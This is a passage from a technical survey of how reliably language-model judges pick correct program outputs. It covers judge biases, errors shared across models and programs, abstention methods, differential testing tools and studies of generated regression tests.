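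The paper reports two kinds of accuracy. The stricter one counts a prediction as right only if the judge made it in both orders. The other leaves out every case where the order changed the prediction. For general-purpose models from outside companies, the paper says the stricter figure was 8 to 24 points lower, although its results include one gap of 39 points, for Llama 3.1 70B on chat answers. On code completions, GPT-5 scored 54.2 percent by the stricter measure and 62.7 percent by the other, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55.6 and 68.1 percent.

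These gaps are larger than the accuracy a user would lose by asking in only one order. GPT-5's two figures imply that its prediction stayed the same in 86 percent of cases. If it reversed its prediction in the other 14 percent, it was right in exactly one of the two orders, so its average accuracy when asked in a single order was 54.2 + 6.8 = 61.0 percent. On that assumption, leaving out the reversals raised GPT-5's accuracy by less than 2 points. For DeepSeek-R1, which was much less stable, the same calculation gives an increase from about 60 to 66 percent.

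They are also not a good estimate for arbitration, because two completions may be about equally good, in which case a changed verdict is not a mistake about any fact. People disagree as well. In a check on 30 examples per setting, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original developer's choice 67 to 83 percent of the time. When one output is correct and another is wrong, a judge's verdicts should depend less on order if it can work out the answer.

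### Notes attached to an option

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a judge responds to remarks about the options that are unrelated to their correctness. They always attached the favourable remark to the first option. In one test, they described the first program in the prompt as a refined revision and the second as an unrefined draft. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on pairs of programs rose from 67.5 to 76.7 percent when the first program was right, and fell from 75.4 to 65.5 percent when the second was right. The average over both orders hardly changed, from 71.5 to 71.1 percent, so reporting only the average would have hidden an effect of about 10 points in each direction.

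Remarks about the options also affected a larger proprietary model, which the paper calls GPT. Without a remark, it picked the right one of two tests 77.5 percent of the time. When the prompt described the right test as having rich formatting and engaging trivia, and the other as plain, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. Here the remark seems to have counted against the right test, perhaps because trivia sounds like a defect in a test.

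An arbitration prompt can avoid these effects by using neutral labels and leaving out both such remarks and the size of each output cluster. The fact that nine programs returned 2 and one returned 3 is evidence, but an arbiter is useful mainly when it can disagree with the majority. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a remark that 90 percent of developers preferred the style of the first option lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on tests from 58.4 to 43.8 percent when that option was right. A judge may therefore overreact to a majority, either by following it or by going against it. A system can instead use a fixed rule to combine the cluster sizes with the verdict afterwards.

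### Favouring one's own programs

Since the same model often writes the candidates and judges them, a preference for its own work would be a serious problem. Crupi and colleagues measured it with a bias coefficient:

b = (programs judged correct − programs actually correct) / (all programs judged).

A positive coefficient means the judge is too generous. On Java functions, GPT-4-turbo had a coefficient of 0.41 for its own programs and between 0.19 and 0.35 for those of the other seven models. The difference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. The other reliable judges showed no such preference. GPT-4-turbo's higher coefficient may have a cause other than self-preference, because a better programmer tends to make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch.

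The study also reports that judges underrate code written by people. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47 percent of the human programs, compared with 28 percent of all correct Java functions. The study gives the first figure as a coefficient of −0.47, which could not have been positive because all the human programs passed their tests. One reason for the higher rejection rate may be that the human programs included solutions to harder tasks. There was a human solution for every task, whereas the correct programs by models came only from tasks that a model could solve.

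Zhao and colleagues instead told the judge that the first option came from its own model family. This changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by at most 3 points, in no consistent direction. The result shows how a small model responds to a label, not whether it prefers programs that it wrote. Together, the two studies give little reason to expect strong self-preference in judging correctness, but they are weak evidence about the large reasoning models of 2026.

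If judges do prefer a familiar style, hiding the code should remove most of that preference, because a number such as 3 has no style. A judge could still choose the output that its own program would have returned, because it understands the task the same way when judging as when writing a program.

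## Measurements of errors that programs and judges share

If every candidate program makes the same mistake, their outputs all fall into one cluster, and the system returns a wrong program without using the arbiter. In one task from *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), the programs had to convert the files in a folder to CSV, and every model in the study wrote a program that ignored subfolders. These programs would have agreed even on a test input that included a subfolder.

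A shared error can also go undetected when programs disagree, because a judge that misreads the specification as most of them do will confirm their wrong output. Many more studies have measured how often programs are wrong together than how often a judge is wrong with them.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Shared errors were a concern before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

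Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main test on a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations.

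*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers supporters of N-version programming by pointing out that the experiment tested only whether failures are statistically independent. Voting may still help when failures are correlated, but multiplying the programs' failure rates won't give the size of the benefit.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used the original specification, 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. Of those programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

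The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the program's 15 conditions depend on. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit in a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent tools, though none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like an ordinary geometry error that an arbiter better at geometry could correct.

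Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Of the possible trios, 68 percent never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. Much of the improvement in the average came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average would be about 173 for a single program and 136 for a trio.

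The remaining failures come almost entirely from shared errors. The published figures fit a group of 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. Any trio with at least two of these programs would also fail on those inputs. There are 5,406 such trios among the 17,296 possible, enough to account for nearly all of the average of 131 failures per trio.

### How often disagreement exposes an error

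Disagreement between programs puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong, but it does not reveal errors they share. Valentin and colleagues measured how often it exposes errors in practice. They had 16 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write ten programs per task, and compared the programs on 1,000 inputs from a fuzzer. Among tasks with at least some error, the programs disagreed on 69 percent of those in MBPP and 66 percent of those in HumanEval.

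On the remaining third, the programs gave wrong outputs but the test found no disagreement. It might have missed some rare differences, since it ran only two randomly chosen programs on each input. But with GPT-4o, testing ten times as many inputs revealed few additional disagreements, so in most of these cases the programs probably all made the same mistake. A few may be vague tasks for which all ten programs follow a reasonable reading that differs from the benchmark's.

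Programs that agree are less likely to be wrong, but they can still share an error. On MBPP, the models' programs gave a wrong output 30 percent of the time on average, and 19 percent of the time on tasks where they showed no disagreement. On HumanEval, the figures were 11 and 5 percent. The lower limit on the error, half the average incoherence, was only 6 percent on MBPP, a fifth of the actual error.

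Valentin and colleagues then varied one setting at a time for GPT-4o, keeping the others at ten programs, a temperature of 0.6 and 1,000 inputs. The table shows the percentage of faulty tasks on which they found a disagreement.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 programs | 40 | 33 |
| 5 programs | 64 | 58 |
| 10 programs | 72 | 70 |
| 25 programs | 77 | 83 |
| 50 programs | 81 | 82 |
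| Temperature 0.2 | 54 | 56 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 71 | 73 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 81 | 76 |
| 100 inputs | 68 | 66 |
| 1,000 inputs | 71 | 73 |
| 10,000 inputs | 74 | 72 |

Adding a second program exposes the most errors for the money, since it reveals them on a third or more of the faulty tasks. Going from 10 programs to 50 added 9 to 11 points and raised the cost for MBPP's 426 tasks from about $9 to $44.

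The gains from more programs and higher temperature may be smaller than they look, because both settings change which tasks count as faulty. Suppose a model has 100 faulty tasks and disagreement exposes 70 of them. A higher temperature then causes occasional errors on 20 tasks that the model used to get right every time. These new errors are easy to detect because the other programs are still correct. The detection rate rises from 70 to 75 percent (90 of 120), even though the 30 original hidden errors remain undetected.

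Incoherence is more reliable for comparing models than for judging a single task. When Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement, the order closely matched a ranking by pass@1, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). This works if disagreement misses a similar share of each model's errors. A model that repeated its mistakes more consistently than the others would look better than it is.

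### Programs that pass their own model's tests

A model's tests can contain the same mistakes as its programs. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 200 contest problems with four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B. When a model wrote both the test inputs and the expected outputs, its programs' pass rate was up to 40 percent higher than on the official tests. When the model wrote only the inputs and a correct human solution supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5 percent.

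The comparison suggests that wrong expected outputs cause most of the inflation, but it is imperfect because the two sets of tests also used different inputs. On some of the hardest problems, a model's programs passed the model's own tests even though none of them solved the problem.

Wrong programs by models also failed in more similar ways than wrong programs by people. Most pairs of model-written programs had a similarity score above 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it seems, because the score also counts shared passes. Two programs that each fail 5 percent of the tests, with no failures in common, would score 0.8. The lower scores for human programs are better evidence, though they could partly reflect people failing more tests.

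The study also had models judge whether a test's expected output was right, which is close to an arbiter's job. QwQ-32B judged official tests with up to 90 percent accuracy. When a model judged tests it had written, most of its errors were accepting wrong expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 also accepted its own programs more readily than QwQ-32B's. Either self-preference or a shared misunderstanding could explain this, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

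### Whether different models make different mistakes

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to use several models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked whether the remaining programs failed on the same inputs.

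On average, 66 percent of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the figure was 72 percent. The edge-case figure matters for arbitration because inputs that distinguish programs are often edge cases.

They also measured what share of the possible gain from voting the programs achieved. For example, if one program is right 88 percent of the time and a vote among independent programs would be right 95 percent, a vote that is right 91 percent of the time achieves 0.43 of the possible gain. The share was 0.24 for five programs from the same model and 0.44 for programs from at least two models. Changing the programming language helped much less than using different models, and changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

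The choice of models mattered a lot. Programs from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash together achieved 69 percent of the possible gain. But no combination beat GPT-OSS-120B alone, which was right 98 percent of the time. Adding a weaker model introduces more mistakes as well as different ones.

Programs that fail in different ways can share the same misunderstanding. On one problem about connected regions in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, yet most of them relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Programs like these would disagree and trigger arbitration, but the arbiter would have only wrong answers to choose from.

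Multiple-choice questions allow more direct measurements, because researchers can easily count how often two models choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so the vote often rejected a correct answer.

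How often two models make the same error varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at pairs of answers to hard science questions where at least one answer was wrong. One pair of models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5 percent of these cases, and another pair did so in 2.1 percent. A developer who wants a second opinion should therefore measure the overlap, because choosing a model from a different company doesn't ensure that its errors will be different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

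The last study also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, whereas Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were more distinct. The findings may conflict because the tasks differed. On contest problems, weak models shared simple faults that strong ones avoided, such as using a slow method that ran out of time. On multiple-choice questions, the few that strong models still miss may have an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both choose the correct answer would be counted as sharing an error.

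*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a faulty reference. Programs by three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which turned out to contain a scale factor that was not in the specification. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was right. The programs and the reference had used different conventions for measuring a polygon whose edges cross. When programs agree with each other but contradict a reference, there is good reason to investigate, but their agreement doesn't show which result is wrong.

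Using different models also can't correct a mistake in the information they all receive. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs, written in different languages with different data structures, that counted satellites in a public catalogue. They agreed on all seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both programs took their definitions from the same list of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the catalogue. Candidate programs and their arbiter can share an error in the same way when they all work from one faulty specification.

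### Hardware designs and formal agreement

*NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges, tests and mathematical proof as ways to decide which digital circuit designs to trust. The designs were written in Verilog, a language for specifying hardware. For each of 78 tasks, four models from 2025 wrote five designs each. The researchers could evaluate 70 of the tasks. They took the ground truth from a *testbench*, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks how it behaves.

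The same four models first judged each design from its specification and code. In the table, the first number is the percentage of correct designs that the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong designs it accepted.

| Judge | Designs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | By Gemini 2.5 Flash | By GPT-OSS-120B | By Qwen 3 Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 / 19 | 68 / 43 | 78 / 48 | 50 / 11 |
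| GPT-OSS-120B | 65 / 12 | 63 / 27 | 75 / 37 | 40 / 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 / 3 | 19 / 5 | 18 / 4 | 8 / 1 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 5 / 0 | 6 / 2 | 11 / 2 | 3 / 0 |

All four models wrote correct designs 56 to 60 percent of the time, but when Gemini and GPT-OSS acted as judges, each one's acceptance rate varied by 33 percentage points depending on which model had written the design. Gemini, for example, accepted roughly two thirds of GPT-OSS's designs and one third of Qwen's. Claude and Qwen accepted few wrong designs, but only because they rejected nearly every design.

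Self-preference doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini accepted GPT-OSS's designs more readily than its own. The results hint at shared error, but the evidence is thin. Gemini was worst at telling correct designs from incorrect ones when judging its own. The gap between its acceptance rates for the two was 25 points, compared with 30 to 43 points for the others. GPT-OSS showed no such weakness. The judges also read code, and the experiment doesn't show whether their verdicts would vary as much if they saw only outputs.

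The second approach was to simulate the designs with a testbench written by a model, then group the designs that behaved alike, as with output clusters. Alvanaki and colleagues kept the designs the same and changed only which model wrote the testbench. When the largest cluster contained designs from all four models, it was correct 84 percent of the time with testbenches by Gemini or GPT-OSS, but only 43 percent of the time with testbenches by Claude.

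A cluster counted as correct only if every design in it was correct, so the 43 percent figure makes the method look worse than it would be in use. In one task, Claude's tests put four faulty designs in a cluster with sixteen correct ones. The cluster counted as wrong, although a design picked at random from it would have been correct 80 percent of the time.

The paper's own method, NoTB, replaces simulation with *sequential equivalence checking*. A tool tries to prove that two designs give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs, and NoTB puts them in the same cluster if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails or runs out of time, the designs stay in separate clusters unless proofs through other designs connect them. NoTB then counts how many of the four models have a design in the largest cluster and accepts the cluster if the count is high enough.

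| Models required in the largest cluster | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision (%) | Share of tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 | 95 | 27 |
| 3 or more | 23 | 20 | 87 | 33 |
| 2 or more | 34 | 29 | 85 | 49 |
| No requirement | 70 | 44 | 63 | 100 |

Accuracy differed most between one model and two. The largest cluster was correct on 15 of 36 tasks when all its designs came from one model, and on 29 of 34 when they came from two or more. The advantage of four models over three rests on only four tasks, so it is much less certain. Even the 95 percent figure has a wide margin of error, from 75 to 99 percent.

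Formal proof of equivalence prevents designs from seeming to agree only because nobody tried an input on which they differ. It does not detect errors that the designs share. On one of the 19 tasks, designs from all four models were provably equivalent and wrong. The method also suits circuits better than ordinary programs, because no tool can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent.

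### Abstaining when agreement is weak

NoTB gives no verdict on tasks where too few models agree. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, apply the same idea to ordinary programs. Their system corrects a program by testing it against a second program that the same model wrote, but only if that second program seems reliable:

1. The model writes ten simple, slow programs for the task, because models get these right more often than efficient ones.
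2. It describes the input format once, and ordinary code uses the description to generate about 300 valid inputs.
3. ExeCRE runs the ten programs and records, for each input, which of them gave the most common output.
4. A statistical method estimates how reliable each program is.
5. If the best program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected outputs for new tests. Otherwise, ExeCRE abstains and uses only the task's public examples.

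The statistical method, the *Dawid–Skene model*, comes from the problem of combining labels from people who make mistakes. It assumes that on each input either the majority or the minority is reliable, and estimates how often each program is on the reliable side. The score is

α = p₁π₁₁ + p₀π₀₀.

Here p₁ is the share of inputs on which the majority is reliable, and p₀ is the share on which the minority is reliable. The probability that the program agrees with a reliable majority is π₁₁, and the probability that it agrees with a reliable minority is π₀₀.

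Dong and colleagues illustrate how the Dawid–Skene model differs from a simple vote with a coupon that is valid for orders of at least 25 with at least three items. Three programs are correct, two wrongly require more than 25, and two wrongly require more than three items. On an order of 25 with five items, only the first bug shows, and the correct answer wins five to two. On an order of 40 with three items, only the second bug shows, with the same result. On an order of 25 with three items, both bugs show, and the four wrong programs outvote the three correct ones. Simple agreement gives the correct programs a score of 13/21 and the wrong ones 11/21. The Dawid–Skene model separates them much more clearly, because each faulty program was also in the minority on another input.

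The table shows how well three methods worked for deciding when to trust a program written by DeepSeek-V3.2, on 182 LiveCodeBench problems from 2025. A program counts as correct if its outputs are right, even if it is slow.

| Method | Trusted programs that were correct (%) | Correct programs that it trusted (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the code | 94 | 45 | 71 |
| Simple agreement, threshold 0.95 | 87 | 60 | 55 |
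| ExeCRE | 87 | 69 | 49 |

The model's own verdicts were the most accurate, but it approved much less often. The results don't show which method would be more accurate if both abstained equally often.

Abstaining reduced false alarms. With GPT-5.2, an earlier method called TextGrad flagged a correct program as wrong on an average of 113 of the 182 problems, and ExeCRE did so on 14. The effect on the final programs was smaller, with pass@1 at 62.7 percent for a single program, 69.9 percent with TextGrad and 72.8 percent with ExeCRE.

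The same experiment included LLMCodeChoice, in which a model picks the output it considers correct. It reached 63.2 percent with GPT-5.2, barely better than a single program, and with Llama 3.1 8B it cut pass@1 from 16.3 to 8.2 percent. These figures come from a competing team's version of the tool, but they fit the earlier evidence that a judge adds little when it is no stronger than the model that wrote the programs.

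A score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance of being correct. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ExeCRE accepted a program on about 94 problems, and about 13 of those programs were wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, half of the accepted programs were wrong.

No threshold can prevent errors of this kind when all ten programs make the same mistake, because each one is in the majority and gets the highest possible score. Dong and colleagues tested whether shared mistakes cause their method to fail, and found that it relied on a wrong program in 3 to 14 percent of cases. But they included only problems where at least one of the ten programs was correct. When all the wrong programs behaved identically, there were only two of them on average, so the correct programs usually had a large majority.

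A second model may not reveal an error either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models answered 46 hard science questions several times each. When both gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it, with average consistency scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. There were only 12 shared wrong answers, but a system that abstained only when a model's own answers varied would have accepted many of them.

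## Evidence from real projects and from a review of the literature

Most of the experiments so far used short tasks with hidden tests to determine which output was right. In a real project, the specification usually covers only part of what the program does. The right response can also depend on what happened earlier. For example, a mail server should accept the command that starts a new message only when no other message is unfinished. When an edit changes a program's output, the developer may have intended that change. Researchers therefore rely on developers to confirm suspected bugs.

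### Disagreements between network programs

Network protocols suit differential testing because separate teams write programs to the same public standard. Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *CornerCase*, tested 38 such programs across five protocols:

1. GPT-5 reads the standard section by section and copies out the sentences that restrict the inputs.
2. For each sentence, it writes tests just inside and just outside the limit.
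3. A script runs each test on every program for that protocol and records the disagreements.
4. GPT-5 reads each disagreement, comments on it and gives a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it is that at least one program breaks the standard.
5. The system groups disagreements that test the same side of the same rule. The researchers inspect the highest-scoring one in each group, usually with a threshold of 8, and report those they believe are bugs.

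| Protocol | Tests | Disagreements | Above the threshold | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP (mail) | 630 | 526 | 84 | 54 |
| DNS (domain names) | 213 | 156 | 28 | 23 |
| BGP (routing) | 98 | 64 | 25 | 20 |
| HTTP (web) | 757 | 297 | 75 | 42 |
| QUIC (connections) | 328 | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 2,026 | 1,059 | 218 | 144 |

The researchers reported 42 bugs. Developers have acknowledged 26 of them and fixed 18 of those, but have not yet answered the other 16 reports. One fixed bug was in the mail server Mailpit, which let a client start a second message before finishing the first. The 144 candidates don't give a false alarm rate, because the researchers often merged related cases into one report. They also discarded some cases as design choices, configurable behaviour or points on which the standard allows more than one response.

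A score is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so that about 80 percent of the disagreements with a score of 8 turn out to be bugs. Singha and colleagues don't report how many bugs they confirmed at each score, so the paper gives no evidence of calibration. Filtering by score greatly reduced the number of disagreements to inspect, but they didn't inspect a random sample for comparison, so nobody knows how much better than chance the scores were at identifying real bugs.

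The judge was also not independent of the tests. GPT-5 wrote them and, for SMTP, HTTP and QUIC, included the expected response, and the judge received the full test record. If GPT-5 misread a rule when writing one of these tests, the judge received an expected response based on that misreading.

A majority vote among the programs would not have been a safe replacement for the judge. Caddy, Nginx and H2O, three of the five web servers, served files for some requests with an invalid Host header (the line that names the site) when they should have returned an error. On any request that all three accepted, the largest-cluster rule would have chosen the wrong response. Caddy's developers have since fixed its behavior.

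### Whether a developer intended the change

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a project's code, with a title and a description of its purpose. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, uses that text as the specification. The tool, Testora, has GPT-4o mini write up to 40 tests for the changed code and runs them on the old and new versions. When the outputs differ, the model answers five questions:

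- Is the difference more than a detail of formatting or wording?
- Could randomness explain it?
- Does the test use only the project's public functions?
- Are its inputs valid?
- Does the new output match what the developer set out to do?

Testora reports the difference only if all five answers point to a real, unintended change. In one case, a pull request for the Python library SciPy was meant only to support more kinds of arrays, but it also changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285. Testora correctly reported this change.

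To measure accuracy, Pradel labelled 164 differences by hand, 139 as intended and 25 as unintended. Testora caught 60 percent of the unintended ones, and 58 percent of its reports were right, which means about 15 correct reports, 11 false alarms and 10 misses. Its overall accuracy was about 87 percent, while a program that called every difference intended would score 85 percent without finding any bugs. Without the model, a tool that reported every difference would be right 15 percent of the time, so Testora's reports are much more worth reading.

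Across four large Python projects, Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes. The new code was wrong in 19 of them, and in the other 11 the developer had fixed a bug without knowing it. An arbiter therefore can't always determine which output is correct from the purpose of a change alone.

Developers had already fixed six of the 19 new bugs. Pradel reported the other 13, and developers confirmed ten and fixed eight. Counting only fixes would miss a bug that developers confirmed but declined to fix because it was unlikely to matter in practice and the repair would have affected a lot of code.

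### Meta's tests for new changes

Meta uses a similar method on its own code. *Catching tests* pass on the old version of a program and fail on the new one, so they can reveal a bug before the change goes live. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), an earlier paper from Meta, argued that generating such tests was the most important open problem in automated test generation.

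*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to write catching tests. The simpler one treats the change as a bug and looks for a test that exposes it. In the other, a model infers the purpose of the change, lists what could go wrong, and builds versions of the old code with those mistakes. The second method then writes tests that those versions fail and runs them on the real change. The first method produced a failing test for 4.0 percent of changes and the second for 7.9 percent.

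Most of these failures are false alarms, often because the change was intentional or the test was badly written. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each rate how likely it is that the failure shows an unexpected bug, and the system takes the middle rating. The system also uses fixed rules to check for certain patterns. One rejects a failure if the test software itself broke. Another gives a failure more weight if a value switched from true to false although nobody had edited the expression that defines it.

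The models' lowest scores identified false alarms with over 98 percent precision on 600 failures that engineers had reviewed by hand. Becker and colleagues warn that this figure means little, because nearly all the failures were false alarms and rejecting every one would have done about as well. They put more weight on the 70 percent of review work saved by using the scores. They believe the discarded failures included no real bugs, but they base this on their experience rather than a measured miss rate.

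After this filtering, reviewers picked the most promising cases and contacted 41 engineers. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. The models, rules and human reviewers together achieved this 19.5 percent success rate, so the models alone would probably have done worse.

The acceptable error rate for an arbiter depends on how quickly a person can check its verdicts. Meta makes checking quick by describing the change in behaviour and asking the engineer whether it was expected, without showing any test code. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. Four false alarms for every real bug would be too many if each took an hour to investigate.

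### Generated tests that protect a bug

Testora and Meta's tools look for evidence of what the developer intended. Many test generators instead treat the current code as correct, and a model that reads faulty code often does the same. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measures the effect of this in 145 pull requests from SciPy, pandas and the quantum-computing library Qiskit.

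The researchers inserted small artificial faults into the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose when it also saw the correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, then wrote a test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. It revised each test up to six times, until the test ran the changed lines and passed. The table shows how the final tests behaved.

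| On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Fails | Passes | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Passes | Passes | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Fails | Fails | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

Tests in the first row check for the wrong behaviour, so they will fail when someone fixes the bug. In one SciPy example, the bug reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in the ordinary way caused an error. The model wrote a test that required this error.

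Tests that protected the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it, but the procedure favoured that result. The model had to keep revising any test that revealed the fault, because such a test failed on the faulty code. The revealing tests in the second row survived only because the researchers kept tests that still failed after the last revision, which an ordinary tool would have discarded. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of requiring these revisions from the model's tendency to treat the code as correct. Showing failing tests to a developer, as Meta does, would at least preserve the useful ones.

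The researchers also put each fault into later versions of the project and reran the same test. In 83 to 91 percent of cases, the test still protected the fault at the end of the history they studied. In nearly all the other cases, it stopped doing so because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This shows that wrong expectations don't correct themselves as a project grows. Because the researchers reinserted the fault every time, the result doesn't measure how long a real bug would last.

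### Expected results from written requirements

Hiding the code from a model is one way to keep it from copying a bug. Ma and Eisty tried this with ten real bugs from Lang, a Java library for tasks such as handling text and numbers. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired code and wrote a plain-language business requirement describing the correct behaviour. Each of five models received the requirement and the method's name and types, then wrote a program to calculate the expected results.

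The researchers compared those results with their own reading of the requirement. Averaged over the bugs, DeepSeek-V3 was right on 89 percent of test cases, Llama 3 70B on 87 percent, Qwen3-Coder 480B on 84 percent, Gemma 3n on 71 percent and Mistral 7B on 66 percent. All five models handled a rule about time zones perfectly, but none did well on one that required counting digits to choose a number type.

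These requirements were probably better than most real ones, because the people who wrote them had already seen the repair. The study also doesn't report how many of the ten bugs the models' expected outputs would have exposed, and a model could be right on 89 percent of test cases but wrong on the few that reveal the bug.

*Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) measured this directly on 36 real Java bugs. The researchers took tests known to expose each bug, removed the expected results and asked GPT-4o mini and StarCoder, an older code model, to fill them in. The completed test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code 54 percent of the time when the prompt included the whole faulty class, and 41 percent of the time when it included only the unfinished test.

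The extra code helped mainly by raising the share of tests that compiled from 49 to 76 percent. If all these percentages refer to the same set of attempts, the share of compiling tests that were correct fell from about 83 to 70 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that faulty code misleads a model about the correct output, though the additional tests that compiled may also have been harder.

### Asking the user

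No judge can infer a preference that nobody has written down, such as which convention to use for the median of an even-length list. Barnaby and colleagues built Socrates, a tool that works out which question to ask.

A Socrates question describes a kind of input, called φ, and offers several possible behaviours, ψ₁ to ψₖ. For the median task, φ could be "the list has an even number of items", and the behaviours could be returning the average, the lower middle value or the upper one. Every candidate program has to fit exactly one option. The value of a question Q is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

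DP(Q) = 1 − max |Hᵢ| / |H|,

where H is the set of remaining candidates and Hᵢ is the set that fits option *i*. Suppose six of twelve candidates return the average, four the lower value and two the upper. The value is 1 − 6/12 = 0.5, so any answer removes at least half of them.

Socrates repeats these steps until all the remaining programs behave alike:

1. For every pair of candidates, find conditions under which their outputs always differ.
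2. Choose a simple condition that separates as many pairs as possible.
3. Group the candidates by what they do under that condition, with at most four groups.
4. Have a language model put the question and options into ordinary language.
5. Remove every candidate that doesn't fit the user's answer.

Each answer a user gives Socrates covers a whole class of inputs, whereas an arbiter's verdict on [5, 1, 4, 2] covers only that list. On image-editing, image-search and data-transformation tasks, Socrates found the intended program every time. Earlier interactive methods, which mostly asked users to supply the correct output for an example, failed on up to 36 percent of tasks. Users also answered Socrates's questions 38 percent more accurately.

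The guarantee holds only if the intended program is among the candidates and the user answers correctly. Socrates also has to reason about all possible inputs, which is much easier in the small special-purpose languages used in these experiments than in ordinary Python. A simpler system could still ask the user whenever an arbiter finds that two outputs both fit the specification.

### Bugs that nobody found

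Confirmed reports don't show how many bugs a method missed. In the CornerCase experiment, 841 disagreements scored below the threshold, and the researchers don't say how many of those were bugs. If they inspected 100 of them at random and found no bugs, they could be about 95 percent confident that no more than 3 percent of the 841, or roughly 25, were bugs. Another 967 tests produced no disagreement, and on some of them every program may have made the same mistake.

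CornerCase also misses rules that a standard implies but never states. Singha and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in which the stated length of a message's data was greater than the actual length. The standard did not explicitly require the two lengths to match.

Testora's recall of 60 percent has a similar limit, because it counts only differences that the generated tests exposed. In a separate run on 525 pull requests, the tests exposed differences in 100 of them. Some of the other 425 may have contained bugs that no test triggered, so recall over all bugs is probably lower than 60 percent.

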